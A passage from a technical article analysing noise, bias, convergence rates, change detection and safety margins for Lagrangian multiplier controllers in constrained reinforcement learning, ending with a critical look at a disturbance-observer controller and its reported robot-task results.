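x_{k+1} = (1 − a − bK_P)x_k − b(μ_k − λ*) − bK_P n_k.

μ is now the slow variable, and the fresh error is ordinary noise in the fast variable, which the two-speed theory allows. The error has mean zero, so it doesn't shift the average violation.

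The error also averages out if the policy learns slowly. Dividing the policy's learning rate by ten divides both a and b by ten. With K_P = 1 and μ fixed, this reduces the standard deviation of the violation from 0.19σ to 0.06σ, although the multiplier stays almost as noisy. Noise from a derivative term averages out in the same way if the term counts both rises and falls.

Three features of real controllers spoil this result. The formulas for them below are derivations made here with standard tools, not published theorems.

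**The floor at zero raises the average multiplier.** Suppose the true violation is zero and the noise follows a bell curve. Write s = K_Pσ for the noise in the multiplier. The average of max(0, μ + K_P n) is

μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. The excess over μ is 0.40s when μ = 0, 0.08s when μ = s and only 0.01s when μ = 2s. With μ = 1, K_P = 1 and σ = 2, the average multiplier is 1.40.

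As with the one-sided derivative term, the integral part can correct this only if λ* is large enough. If λ* is 1, μ settles at about 0.38. If λ* is less than 0.40s (0.80 in this example), the cost ends up below the limit.

This bias has the same origin as the published √α bias at a kink, which vanishes as the step shrinks. But it depends on K_P and σ, so reducing K_I has no effect on it.

**With rescaling, noise in λ lowers the average weight on cost.** Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which gives cost a weight of w = λ/(1 + λ) and reward a weight of 1 − w. Because w rises more slowly as λ grows, an upward error in λ adds less weight than an equal downward error removes. For example, if λ is 0 at half of the updates and 2 at the other half, the weights on cost are 0 and 2/3, which average 1/3. A constant λ of 1, which has the same average, would give a weight of 1/2.

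A slow policy responds to the average weights, so its effective multiplier is the average of w divided by the average of 1 − w. This simplifies to

λ_eff = 1/[average of 1/(1 + λ)] − 1.

For small errors with standard deviation s around an average λ̄, this is close to

λ_eff ≈ λ̄ − s²/(1 + λ̄).

In the example above, the effective multiplier is 0.5 instead of 1. This bias makes training less safe, while the bias from the floor makes it more cautious.

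The integral part can again compensate, but only after some extra violations. Suppose λ* is 3 and a smaller batch doubles s from 1 to 2. By the approximate formula, the average multiplier must rise from 3.24 to 3.83 to keep the same effect. With K_I = 0.01, the integral part produces that rise only after the violations add up to about 59 cost points.

**Using one batch twice adds a covariance.** In the algorithm of Stooke and colleagues, the same batch sets λ and supplies the gradient for the policy update. Let G be the true gradient of the average cost and G + ε the estimate from the batch. The penalty part of the update is λ_k(G + ε_k). If λ_k = λ̄ + K_P n_k, its average is

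λ̄G + K_P Cov(n, ε).

A slower policy doesn't remove the second term, because it is a bias that pushes in the same direction at every update.

For the simplest policy-gradient method, the covariance has a clear meaning. Let C be the cost of one episode and z the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. The method estimates G by averaging (C − J_C)z over n independent episodes. The measurement error is the average of C − J_C over the same episodes, so

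Cov(n_k, ε_k) = (1/n) × average of (C − J_C)²z = (1/n)∇Var(C) = ∇σ².

The second step holds because multiplying by z and averaging gives a gradient. Changes in J_C contribute nothing, because C − J_C has mean zero. The bias therefore acts like an extra penalty of K_Pσ² in the objective, which pushes the policy towards less variable costs.

This push can be large when disasters are rare. In the earlier example, an episode costs 15 normally and 215 in a disaster, the chance of disaster p is 5%, and a batch has 20 episodes. Suppose training can change only p. The average cost changes at a rate of 200 per unit of p, and the variance at a rate of 40,000(1 − 2p) = 36,000. The bias is then worth

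K_P × 36,000/(20 × 200) = 9K_P

extra units of multiplier. With K_P = 0.05, that is 0.45.

For 500 independent outputs with a flag rate of 2%, the bias is 0.0019K_P. A controller for flag rates needs a large gain K_P because the violations are so small. If K_P is 100, so that a violation of one percentage point raises λ by 1, the bias is about 0.19.

The push towards consistent behaviour may be welcome, but its strength depends on the batch size and the gain rather than on any choice about safety. The integral term can offset the part of the bias that acts like extra weight on the average cost, but not any remaining push against variability.

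Designers can reduce or avoid the problem in several ways. Smoothing with ρ = 0.95 gives the newest measurement a weight of only 0.05, which cuts the bias by a factor of 20. Setting λ from earlier batches removes the bias but adds delay. The published pseudocode for RCPO already does this, because it updates the multiplier after the policy. A designer could also use half of the batch to set λ and the other half to compute the gradient, but both would be noisier.

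### Rates proved in 2025 and 2026

Classical convergence theorems describe what happens after infinitely many updates. Recent ones bound the error after a finite number.

*O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, 2025) studies methods that combine fast and slow updates with shrinking step sizes, including two-speed Lagrangian optimisation. If both step sizes are proportional to 1/k, the mean squared error after k updates is at most of order 1/k. If the slow step becomes negligible relative to the fast one, the bound is 1/k^a for any a below 1. The previous best bound was 1/k^(2/3). Halving the typical error could take eight times as many updates under the old bound, but close to four times as many under the new one. The proof allows noise but requires contractive updates, which on average bring any two starting points closer together, and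 neural network training isn't guaranteed to meet this condition.

Many theorems about constrained reinforcement learning don't describe the final policy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes average-iterate guarantees from last-iterate guarantees. An average-iterate guarantee covers a mixture that picks a policy at random from all those produced during training. If training alternates between policies with average costs of 15 and 35, the mixture has an average cost of 25 and meets a limit of 25, even though half of its policies exceed that limit. A last-iterate guarantee covers the final policy.

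Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, prove such a guarantee for a method that changes the standard loop in two ways. The first is a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy's choices, which gives each λ a single best policy. The second is a leak in the multiplier. Leaving out the bounds that confine λ, and with κ for the strength of the leak, the rule is

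λ_{k+1} = (1 − ακ)λ_k + α × (violation).

This is integral feedback in which older violations gradually count for less. When λ stops changing, the violation equals κλ, so the leak leaves a small lasting violation. Lu and colleagues make κ and the entropy bonus proportional to ε, the error they tolerate in both reward and cost.

The proof allows the multiplier λ to change at a finite rate, whereas the classical argument requires it to change infinitely slowly. Each policy step removes part of the distance to the best policy for the current λ, and each change in λ moves that target. If the changes in λ are small enough, the policy keeps up. The next table shows how small they must be, leaving out constants and logarithms.

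| Policy steps per multiplier update | Total policy steps | Multiplier step | Extra work to halve ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε⁵ | ε⁴ | 32 times |
| 1, from a well-trained start | 1/ε^3.5 | ε^2.5 | 11 times |
| 2, from a well-trained start | 1/ε^2.75 | ε^1.75 | 7 times |
| About log(1/ε) | 1/ε² | ε | 4 times |

In a well-trained start, the policy is already close to the best one for the initial λ. The policy steps follow the natural policy gradient, which accounts for how much each change alters the policy's choices.

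Earlier last-iterate bounds for methods that update both variables together include 1/ε⁶ and 1/ε¹⁰. Some assume that an episode can start in any state, which Lu and colleagues do not require. Another bound, 1/ε⁴, covers more general policies but relies on a condition that fails for log-linear policies, which are simple policies that choose actions using a weighted sum of features.

In a small test problem with two actions, the standard method kept oscillating, while a version of the new one settled at the best policy that satisfied the constraint. The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition), and it applies to policies stored as a table of states and actions. An extension covers log-linear policies if the features are accurate enough.

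The rates in the table also assume exact policy updates and exact values of the cost, so σ doesn't appear in them. Lu and colleagues do analyse errors in the estimated value of each action. If those errors don't shrink, they leave an error in the policy that further updates can't remove.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues suggested that analysing constrained training as a control problem might remove the need for the multiplier to change slowly. The 2026 convergence rates for taking one policy step per multiplier update still depend on a slowly changing multiplier. Even from a well-trained start, reducing the error tenfold requires making the multiplier step about 300 times smaller.

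## How soon a change can be noticed and corrected

A better design might react faster to real changes, or less to noise, than the loops described so far. But some limits apply to every design that meets the assumptions used to derive them.

### Detecting a jump in the flag rate

Detecting a change faster generally means accepting more false alarms. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a policy's outputs, and at some update the rate jumps to 2%. A monitor that raised an alarm at every flag would detect the jump after about 50 outputs on average, but before the jump it would have raised a false alarm about every 100 outputs.

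Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out the best possible exchange between the two. Let γ be the average number of outputs between false alarms. In the worst case, the average delay is at least about

ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between outputs after and before the change. For flag rates p₀ before and p₁ after, it is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

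D is the average amount of evidence of the change in one output. For a rise from 1% to 2%, it is 0.0139 − 0.0099, or about 0.0039. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per 100,000 outputs, ln γ is 11.5 and the formula gives about 2,900 outputs, or six updates of 500 outputs each.

The bound assumes independent outputs, known flag rates and a sudden, lasting change. It is also asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. At one false alarm per 100,000 outputs, it is still far from accurate, as the best-known detector shows.

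That detector is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each output adds the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at the new rate than at the old one. A flag adds ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.693, and an unflagged output adds ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.
3. If the score falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero.
4. If the score reaches a threshold h, CUSUM raises the alarm.

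One flag raises the score by more than 68 clean outputs lower it. The score tends to fall when 1% of outputs are flagged, and to rise by an average of 0.0039 per output when 2% are. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes how hospitals use the same weights to monitor surgeons, with a bad outcome in place of a flag.

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the average interval between false alarms is longer than e^h. A threshold of 11.5 would therefore be safe for the example, but it is much stricter than necessary. The score takes hundreds of outputs to rise and fall, so 100,000 outputs contain only a few hundred separate chances of a false alarm, and a threshold of about 5.5 is enough. Working out the example directly gives these delays:

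| Outputs between false alarms | ln γ / D | Average delay of CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,400 | 660 |
| 100,000 | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 1,800 |

So the real delay is two or three updates rather than six. It can't be much shorter, because a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every false-alarm rate (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). The formula does correctly give the delay added by reducing false alarms, which is about 2.3/0.0039 = 590 outputs for each tenfold reduction.

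Hospital statisticians set the threshold by simulation instead of using the asymptotic formula. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* recommends simulating many sequences without a change and choosing the threshold that gives the desired share of false alarms. The same method would work for flag rates, and the simulation could include several outputs per prompt. If, as in the earlier example, 500 outputs with shared prompts give only as much information as 200 independent ones, the delay would be roughly 2.5 times as long.

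### What the running score adds

A simpler monitor could raise the alarm whenever the latest batch of 500 contains 12 or more flags. At a 1% flag rate, this gives a false alarm about once in 190 updates, close to the one in 200 assumed above. If the rate doubles to 2%, this rule takes 3.3 updates on average to detect the change, compared with about 2.7 for a CUSUM that checks its score after each batch. If the rate rises to only 1.5%, the rule takes about 13 updates, while a CUSUM designed for that change takes about 7. Adding up evidence across batches is therefore most useful for small changes, where each output supplies much less evidence because D shrinks roughly with the square of the change.

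The designer has to choose p₁ in advance, though nobody knows how bad the next change will be. Lorden also analysed a version that tries all possible new values and keeps the one that fits best. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that this version has the same delay, to leading order, as a detector given the new value, but needs more computation.

CUSUM is closely related to the ordinary multiplier rule. For a batch of n outputs with a measured flag rate m, the weights add up to

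0.703n × (m − 0.0144).

Apart from the scale, the CUSUM update is the same as integral feedback with a limit of 1.44% and a floor at zero. A multiplier that starts at zero therefore accumulates evidence of a rise from 1% to 2% about as efficiently as possible. CUSUM triggers no response until its score reaches the threshold, but the multiplier starts changing the policy immediately, which also changes the flag rate being measured.

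The same theory applies to average costs. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the cost jumps by Δ, each update provides Δ²/(2σ²) of evidence. In the first example with the reference loop, σ was 2 and the measured cost was 4 above the limit. With one false alarm per 200 updates, CUSUM would take about 2.5 updates to detect a real jump of that size, including the update in which it appears. A jump of 1 would take about 19 updates.

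*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied Lorden's bound to language models. A monitor reads an answer token by token to detect when the model starts to make things up. Itkin estimated D at 3.5 per token, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens the bound gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, but every detector missed more than two thirds of all cases. With missed cases included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

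Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which uses less than a quarter of the information in its inputs. The figure of 1.3 is also uncertain, because it relies on a bell-curve model of the inputs that Itkin found to fit badly, and because 100 tokens is a short interval for an asymptotic formula. Still, the experiment suggests that a monitor can perform far worse than its data would allow.

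### Deming's funnel

A multiplier can respond a little to every measurement instead of waiting for an alarm, but then it also responds when nothing has changed. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated the harm in this with a funnel experiment. Olsen (2007) notes in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* that Deming credited the experiment to Lloyd Nelson.

Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target and marks where it comes to rest. If the funnel stays still, the marble lands at a random distance ε_k from the target on drop k. A well-meaning operator might instead correct every miss in full. If the marble lands 3 centimetres to the left, the operator moves the funnel 3 centimetres to the right of its current position. The next drop then lands at

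ε_{k+1} − ε_k.

Correcting every random deviation in full doubles the variance, because the variances of the two errors add, as they do in the raw difference used in derivative feedback.

Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, lists 15 drops from one of Deming's demonstrations. The average squared miss was 7.6 with the funnel fixed and 20.7 with full correction. It more than doubled because successive errors in this short series often had opposite signs. Georgantzas and Orsini, in *Tampering Dynamics*, give the example of a conference-room thermostat that people adjust according to how the room feels as they walk in, which makes the temperature vary more than if they had left it alone.

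In constrained training, the funnel's position corresponds to the true cost and the marble to the measured cost. Suppose the true cost is exactly at the limit and the controller corrects a fraction g of each measured violation by the next update. Then

x_{k+1} = (1 − g)x_k − gn_k,

and in the long run

Var(x) = σ² · g/(2 − g).

With g = 1, the variance of the measured cost doubles from σ² to 2σ², and the true cost, which would otherwise be constant, has a variance of σ². This happened in the reference loop at K_P = 10. With g = 0.1, the variance of the true cost is only 0.05σ².

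Another of Deming's rules also corrects the full miss but measures the new position from the target instead of from the funnel's current position. The marble then lands on alternate sides of the target, further and further away. The reference loop does the same at its stability limit of K_P = 19.5.

Deming's conclusion depends on the process staying constant when it is left alone. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that such cases are uncommon in industries with continuous processes, where automatic control has worked well for decades. *EWMA and industrial applications to feedback adjustment and control* confirms Deming's claim for independent errors but recommends feedback based on a moving average when the process drifts. In constrained training, the policy changes at every update, so its cost can drift too, and the best g lies between zero and one.

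### The best gain for a drifting cost

Suppose the true cost c_k follows a random walk, changing at each update by an independent amount with standard deviation q. A tracker estimates it by moving a fraction g of the way towards each new measurement:

ĉ_k = ĉ_{k−1} + g(m_k − ĉ_{k−1}).

This is an exponential moving average with ρ = 1 − g. Let V be the long-run variance of its error. By the next update the cost has moved, so the old estimate has an error variance of P = V + q². The tracker gives the old estimate a weight of 1 − g and the new measurement a weight of g, and the resulting variance is

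V = (1 − g)²P + g²σ².

Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives (1 − g)P = gσ². Putting this back into the equation for V gives V = gσ². Since P − V = q², it follows that

g²/(1 − g) = q²/σ².

The best gain depends only on the ratio of drift to noise.

| Drift per update, q | Best gain, g | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 0.01 | 0.10σ |
| 0.1σ | 0.095 | 0.31σ |
| 0.3σ | 0.26 | 0.51σ |
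| σ | 0.62 | 0.79σ |

If the drift and the noise both follow bell curves, this tracker is a Kalman filter, and no other method using the same measurements has a smaller average squared error. The error changes little near the best gain. At q = 0.1σ, a gain of 0.05 or 0.2 raises the error only to 0.34σ or 0.36σ, while a gain of 0.5 raises it to 0.58σ.

For small drifts, the error is close to √(qσ). Halving the error requires cutting σ to a quarter, which takes sixteen times as many episodes per update.

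A controller's information limits how well it can correct violations, even if it can move the cost freely between updates. The violation would still contain the tracking error and the newest drift, so at q = 0.1σ its standard deviation would be at least 0.32σ. The controller would reach that minimum by removing 9.5% of each measured violation. Removing all of it would raise the standard deviation to 1.005σ.

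The reference loop differs slightly because a violation shrinks by 5% per update on its own. If a random disturbance of 0.1σ is added to the violation at every update, the best setting is K_P ≈ 0.6, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.26σ. If λ* is known and constant, no other controller can do better. If λ* changes, the loop also needs integral feedback. *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) argues more generally that the right control scheme depends on the disturbance, the dynamics of the process and the costs.

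### A lower bound on settling time times noise

In *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*, Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022) prove a different kind of limit for methods that minimise a quadratic function by following noisy gradients with momentum and fixed settings. If the error shrinks by a factor r at each step, the settling time is T = 1/(1 − r). The noise amplification J is the long-run average squared distance from the minimum.

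The result depends on the condition number κ, which is the largest curvature of the function divided by the smallest. For the least favourable function with n parameters and largest curvature L,

J × T ≥ (σ_g²/L²) × (n − 1)κ²/4,

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the gradient noise in each parameter. No choice of step size and momentum gets below this.

With κ = 100, plain gradient descent has a settling time of about 50 steps at its fastest setting. The heavy-ball method, which adds momentum, needs only 5.5. But it amplifies noise more, by a factor on the order of √κ = 10, so the product of settling time and noise amplification hardly changes.

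Slowing down helps only against some kinds of noise. If the errors are in the gradient, the step size multiplies them, so a slow enough method can make their effect as small as desired. If the errors are added directly to the parameters, they accumulate under a slow method, and the best possible J grows in proportion to the settling time. Constrained training has both kinds of noise. Smaller gains reduce the effect of measurement noise, but random changes in the policy affect the cost whatever the gains are, and a slow multiplier takes longer to correct them.

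The theorem concerns the minimum of one function, so it does not cover multiplier loops, where the goal of constrained training is a balance between policy and multiplier. The method of calculation still applies. Mohammadi and colleagues derive a variance formula for any process in which each value depends on the previous two. Integral feedback in the reference loop is such a process, and their formula gives exactly the variance derived for it earlier.

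A version of the tradeoff carries over as well. With proportional feedback in the reference loop, the settling time multiplied by the variance of the violation is

σ²(1 − a/a′)²/(2 − a′), for a′ up to 1.

When feedback is much faster than the policy's own settling but still gentle, the product of settling time and variance is about σ²/2, so halving the settling time doubles the variance. The product goes to zero as K_P does, because a policy that settles without feedback adds no measurement noise.

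The condition number κ matters when several constraints share one gain. Suppose there are two constraints, each with its own multiplier, and the policy settles fully after every change. One extra unit of multiplier lowers the first cost by 2 and the second by 0.02, so κ is 100. With integral feedback and a small shared gain K_I, the variance of the first cost is K_Iσ², and the second cost takes 50/K_I updates to settle. The product of this variance and settling time is 50σ². If each multiplier has a gain suited to its own constraint, the product of variance and settling time is σ²/2 for both constraints. Separate gains therefore help far more here than adding momentum.

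### Bode's sensitivity integral

Feedback that reduces slow disturbances usually amplifies fast ones. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found the exact relation in the 1940s while studying amplifiers. Let S(ω) be the size of an oscillation in the true cost with feedback, divided by its size without, for a disturbance that advances by ω radians per update. Then, in the version for separate updates,

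∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0, taken from ω = 0 to π.

Any frequencies at which S is below 1 must be paid for at others where it is above 1. The result holds under four conditions:

- The loop is linear and its gains are constant.
- The loop is stable with feedback.
- The policy would also settle without feedback. If it would not, the integral is positive and the tradeoff is worse.
- A measurement takes at least one update to affect the cost.

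The reference loop with proportional feedback meets all four if λ stays above zero.

| Cycle of the disturbance | S with K_P = 1 | S with K_P = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 100 updates | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 10 updates | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| 4 updates | 1.05 | 1.38 |
| 2 updates | 1.05 | 2.05 |

The gentle controller reduces disturbances with cycles longer than about 14 updates and hardly affects the rest. The aggressive one reduces those with cycles longer than about six updates but doubles a disturbance that alternates at every update. Integral feedback with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional part mainly amplifies disturbances near the loop's own 63-update cycle, multiplying them by about 2.7.

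Bode's integral concerns disturbances to the true cost, but measurement errors also affect that cost. To remove a slow disturbance, the controller has to respond to slow changes in the measurement, including those caused by errors. At K_P = 10, only 5% of a very slow disturbance gets through, but 95% of a very slow measurement error ends up in the true cost. At K_P = 1, the figures are 33% and 67%. For very slow changes, the two percentages always add up to 100% with any controller.

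Fast measurement noise is easier to filter out. *Passivity-Based Generalization of Primal-Dual Dynamics for Non-Strictly Convex Cost Functions* (2018) simulates a multiplier method based on the augmented Lagrangian and finds that noise affects it heavily, while versions with filters do better. Bode's integral still applies to filtered loops, so a filter can only change which disturbances the loop amplifies.

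The theorem doesn't cover a controller that breaks any of the four conditions. Gains that change during training, the floor at zero and one-sided derivative feedback all make the loop nonlinear or time-varying. Such controllers may still face the tradeoff, but this integral can't prove that they do.

### How far below the limit to aim

If the average cost is exactly at the limit d, noise puts the true cost over d about half the time. Using a target below d in the multiplier rule makes this less frequent. In a linear loop, the lower target reduces the average cost without changing how much the cost varies. If the violation is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the true cost exceeds d in 10% of updates when the target is 1.28s below d, in 1% when it is 2.33s below, and in 0.1% when it is 3.09s below.

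The next table applies the 1% figure to four controllers from the earlier tables, with a limit of 25 and σ = 2.

| K_I | K_P | Std. dev. of true cost | Margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 1.3 | 23.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.84 | 6.6 | 18.4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 2.1 | 22.9 |

Keeping a margin below the limit reduces reward. Near the solution, λ* is the reward lost for each point of lower cost, so with λ* = 1 the third controller loses at least about 6.6 points of reward and the second about 1.3. The fast undamped controller returns to the limit sooner after a change, but it needs such a large margin that the policy is more restricted all the time.

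The measured cost will still often exceed the limit of 25. With the second controller and a target of 23.7, it does so in about 27% of batches, although the true cost exceeds the limit in only 1% of updates. A designer who kept lowering the target until the measured cost stopped exceeding the limit would give up far more reward than necessary.

Allowing each update a 1% chance of being bad also means about ten bad updates in a run of 1,000, probably in a few clusters because neighbouring updates have similar costs. Limiting the chance to one in 100,000 per update is enough to be 99% sure of having none. That takes a margin of 4.26s, or 2.3 points for the second controller.

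These figures assume a bell curve, which is reasonable when a loop averages many measurement errors, but less so when rare disasters cause most of the harm. Under Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with the same standard deviation, the margin must be 9.95s to guarantee at most a 1% chance of exceeding it.

The margin also has to be measured from the average that training actually reaches. As the earlier calculations showed, the floor at zero and other nonlinear reactions shift that average. *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal--dual dynamics with sampled constraints* (2026) notes that sampling a constraint before applying a nonlinear reaction changes the dynamics. If the classifier is biased, the margin needs a further allowance equal to that bias.

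A drifting cost requires a minimum margin. With noise σ = 2 and drift q = 0.2, the best controller leaves a standard deviation of 0.65, so a 1% allowance needs a margin of 1.5. Collecting sixteen times as many episodes per update would cut the margin to about 0.8, while reducing the drift to 0.05 would cut it to 0.74. If the drift comes from the policy's own updates, making each update a quarter of the size would achieve this reduction. Training would then need about four times as many updates to change the policy by the same amount, so it would take about four times as many episodes in total instead of sixteen times as many.

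### Limiting the policy change per update

Smaller steps can also guarantee a limit on how far the flag rate rises in one update. Suppose the optimiser keeps the KL divergence of the new policy's outputs from the old policy's below some value ε. A flag depends only on the output, so the divergence between the flag rates before and after the update is also below ε. The formula for D then gives the limit on the rise.

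| KL limit per update, ε | Highest possible flag rate after one update, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5% |
| 0.0039 | 2.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% |

The limit has to apply to whole outputs, because a divergence of 0.0001 per token adds up to 0.02 over a 200-token answer. PPO's usual clipping discourages large changes but doesn't enforce such a limit, so a designer who wants the guarantee has to measure the divergence after each update and undo or shrink steps that are too large. The guarantee is also weaker when costs can be very high. If an episode's cost can reach 1,000, moving 1% of the probability to the worst episodes can raise the average by 10.

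Repeated small steps can still add up to a large change. A limit on each step helps because it bounds how much can happen before the controller notices. Suppose the average cost can rise by at most δ per update. A smoothed measurement with a lag of ℓ updates is then at most ℓδ too low on average. To be 99% sure that the true cost of the latest measured policy is within the limit, the smoothed cost must be below the limit by

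ℓδ + 2.33 × (standard deviation of the smoothed cost).

With σ = 2, this gives:

| ρ | Lag | Margin if δ = 0.5 | Margin if δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 10.2 | 1.7 |

The tighter limit on δ reduces the margin only when a filter is used, because it makes heavier smoothing safe. With the best filter in each column, a tenfold reduction in δ cuts the margin by about half. If the measured outputs are eight updates old, their age adds another 8δ to the margin, which is 4 points for the larger δ and 0.4 for the smaller.

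A step limit also slows corrections. If the cost can fall by at most 0.05 per update, removing a violation of 10 takes at least 200 updates. Tight step limits therefore suit a policy that starts out safe. An unsafe starting policy needs larger steps until its cost is below the safety limit.

A cap on the multiplier also limits how quickly a violation can be corrected. In the reference loop, with perfect measurements and λ held 5 above λ*, a violation of 10 takes 14 updates to return to the limit. With λ held 20 above λ*, it takes 5 updates. A faster detector can't shorten this time, because it depends only on how far the multiplier can rise above λ* and how quickly the policy responds.

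## Controllers that claim speed without the noise

Several recent designs replace the PID rule with something more elaborate, and their papers promise quicker or steadier control.

| Design | Takes in | Computes | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance observer | Measured cost and its rate of change | An estimate of everything that moves the cost apart from λ | λ |
| Residual control | Measured violation and a stored multiplier | The gap between the stored multiplier and the penalty for this update | That penalty and a new stored multiplier |
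| Prediction | Cost, and the gradients of reward and cost | Simulated future updates | The first λ of the best sequence |
| Structural dual adaptation | Reward and cost of every episode in the batch | The lowest point of a curve built from them | λ |

All four use the same finite batches as the PID rule, so they can avoid the tradeoff only by extracting more information from those batches.

### Disturbance observers

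Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) comes from industrial engineering. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies it to the multiplier by treating the cost like a moving object that λ pushes down:

acceleration of the cost = f − λ.

The disturbance f stands for everything else, such as the pull of reward-learning. An observer is a calculation that estimates a quantity nobody measures. This one moves its estimate f̂ towards f at a rate set by the observer gain ω_o:

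f̂′ = ω_o(f − f̂), where f = acceleration + λ.

The controller also replaces the limit d with a moving target r, which starts at the policy's initial cost and settles smoothly at d. If the initial cost is c₀ and isn't changing, the target after t updates is

r = d + (c₀ − d)(1 + c_r t)e^(−c_r t),

where c_r sets the speed. With c₀ = 75, d = 25 and c_r = 0.1, the target is 62 after 10 updates, 45 after 20 and 27 after 50. The moving target keeps a large initial violation from piling up in the running sum. Here it keeps out 1,000 cost points, or 10 units of multiplier at K_I = 0.01. For a policy that starts out safe, the target begins below the limit and rises, so it is temporarily stricter than d.

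Let e be the measured cost minus r. The multiplier rule, with two further gains k₁ and k₂, is

λ = k₁e + k₂e′ + f̂ − r″.

Putting this λ into the observer's equation gives f̂′ = ω_o(e″ + k₂e′ + k₁e). Adding that up over time and substituting it back leaves

λ = (k₁ + ω_o k₂)e + (k₂ + ω_o)e′ + ω_o k₁ × (running sum of e) − r″.

Apart from the moving target, this is a PID controller. The observer adds no new information, and raising ω_o raises all three gains, especially the derivative gain. The next table uses the paper's default values, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, in the reference loop. The limit is fixed, the controller uses raw differences that count both rises and falls, and the last column again shows a noise-free rise of 1 in λ*.

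| ω_o | K_P | K_I | K_D | Std. dev. of violation | Std. dev. of multiplier | Peak violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.10σ | 0.25σ | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.28σ | 1.6σ | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 5.01 | 0.74σ | 11σ | 0.30 |

The loop is unstable above ω_o = 9.4. At ω_o = 5, the observer does little better than the ordinary controller with K_I = 0.4 and K_P = 1. That controller held the peak to 0.35, with violation noise of 0.46σ and multiplier noise of 1.23σ.

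The theory instead favours a large ω_o. It assumes that f changes at a rate of at most L_f, so the error in f̂ eventually falls to L_f/ω_o or less. Independent sampling errors have no such rate limit, because they are redrawn at every update, however slowly the policy changes. To address this, an appendix bounds the largest jump over a fixed number of updates, with high probability. That bound is too loose to be useful. With the paper's KL target of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99, it allows the average cost to change in one update by 40 times the highest cost an episode can have.

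The simplest form of the resulting guarantee also requires k₂² to be at least 4k₁. The default values don't meet this condition, since they give k₂² = 0.0001 and 4k₁ = 0.4. With these defaults, the paper's error equation describes an oscillation with a period of 20 updates, whose amplitude takes about 139 updates to halve.

In practice, the software estimates a lower bound for ω_o during training. Part of the bound is (L₁ − k₁)/k₂, where L₁ is the largest ratio seen so far between a change in the cost's acceleration and a change in the cost. If the true cost never moves and the measurements contain only bell-curve noise, the ratio exceeds 3.2 at half of all updates, whatever σ is. Even an L₁ of 3.2 would put ω_o above 300, and L₁ can only grow because it is a maximum. Applied literally, the formula would therefore make the controller very aggressive in response to noise alone.

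### The observer's results

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* compares the observer with PID control and the plain integral rule on twelve robot tasks, with five random seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The table shows the percentage of training episodes that exceeded the limit on some of these tasks. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and TD3 is an algorithm that reuses old data.

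| Task and algorithm | Plain rule | PID | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81 ± 19 | 72 ± 25 | 47 ± 22 |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64 ± 23 | 49 ± 15 | 34 ± 8 |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75 ± 2 | 73 ± 6 | 71 ± 3 |
| CarButton, PPO | 90 ± 19 | 85 ± 17 | 50 ± 17 |
| CarCircle, TRPO | 40 ± 1 | 41 ± 4 | 18 ± 3 |
| CarCircle, TD3 | 53 ± 1 | 39 ± 2 | 48 ± 7 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, the observer's 25-point advantage over PID on RacecarGoal with PPO is only about 1.7 standard errors. Its advantages on CarButton with PPO and CarCircle with TRPO are much clearer. With TD3, the observer barely helps on RacecarGoal. On CarCircle, it violates the limit more often than PID, but by smaller amounts.

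Some of the reporting is unreliable. For three of the four algorithms, the main results table lists the appendix's CarGoal numbers under CarPush, and for two of those three it also swaps the numbers for PID and the plain rule.

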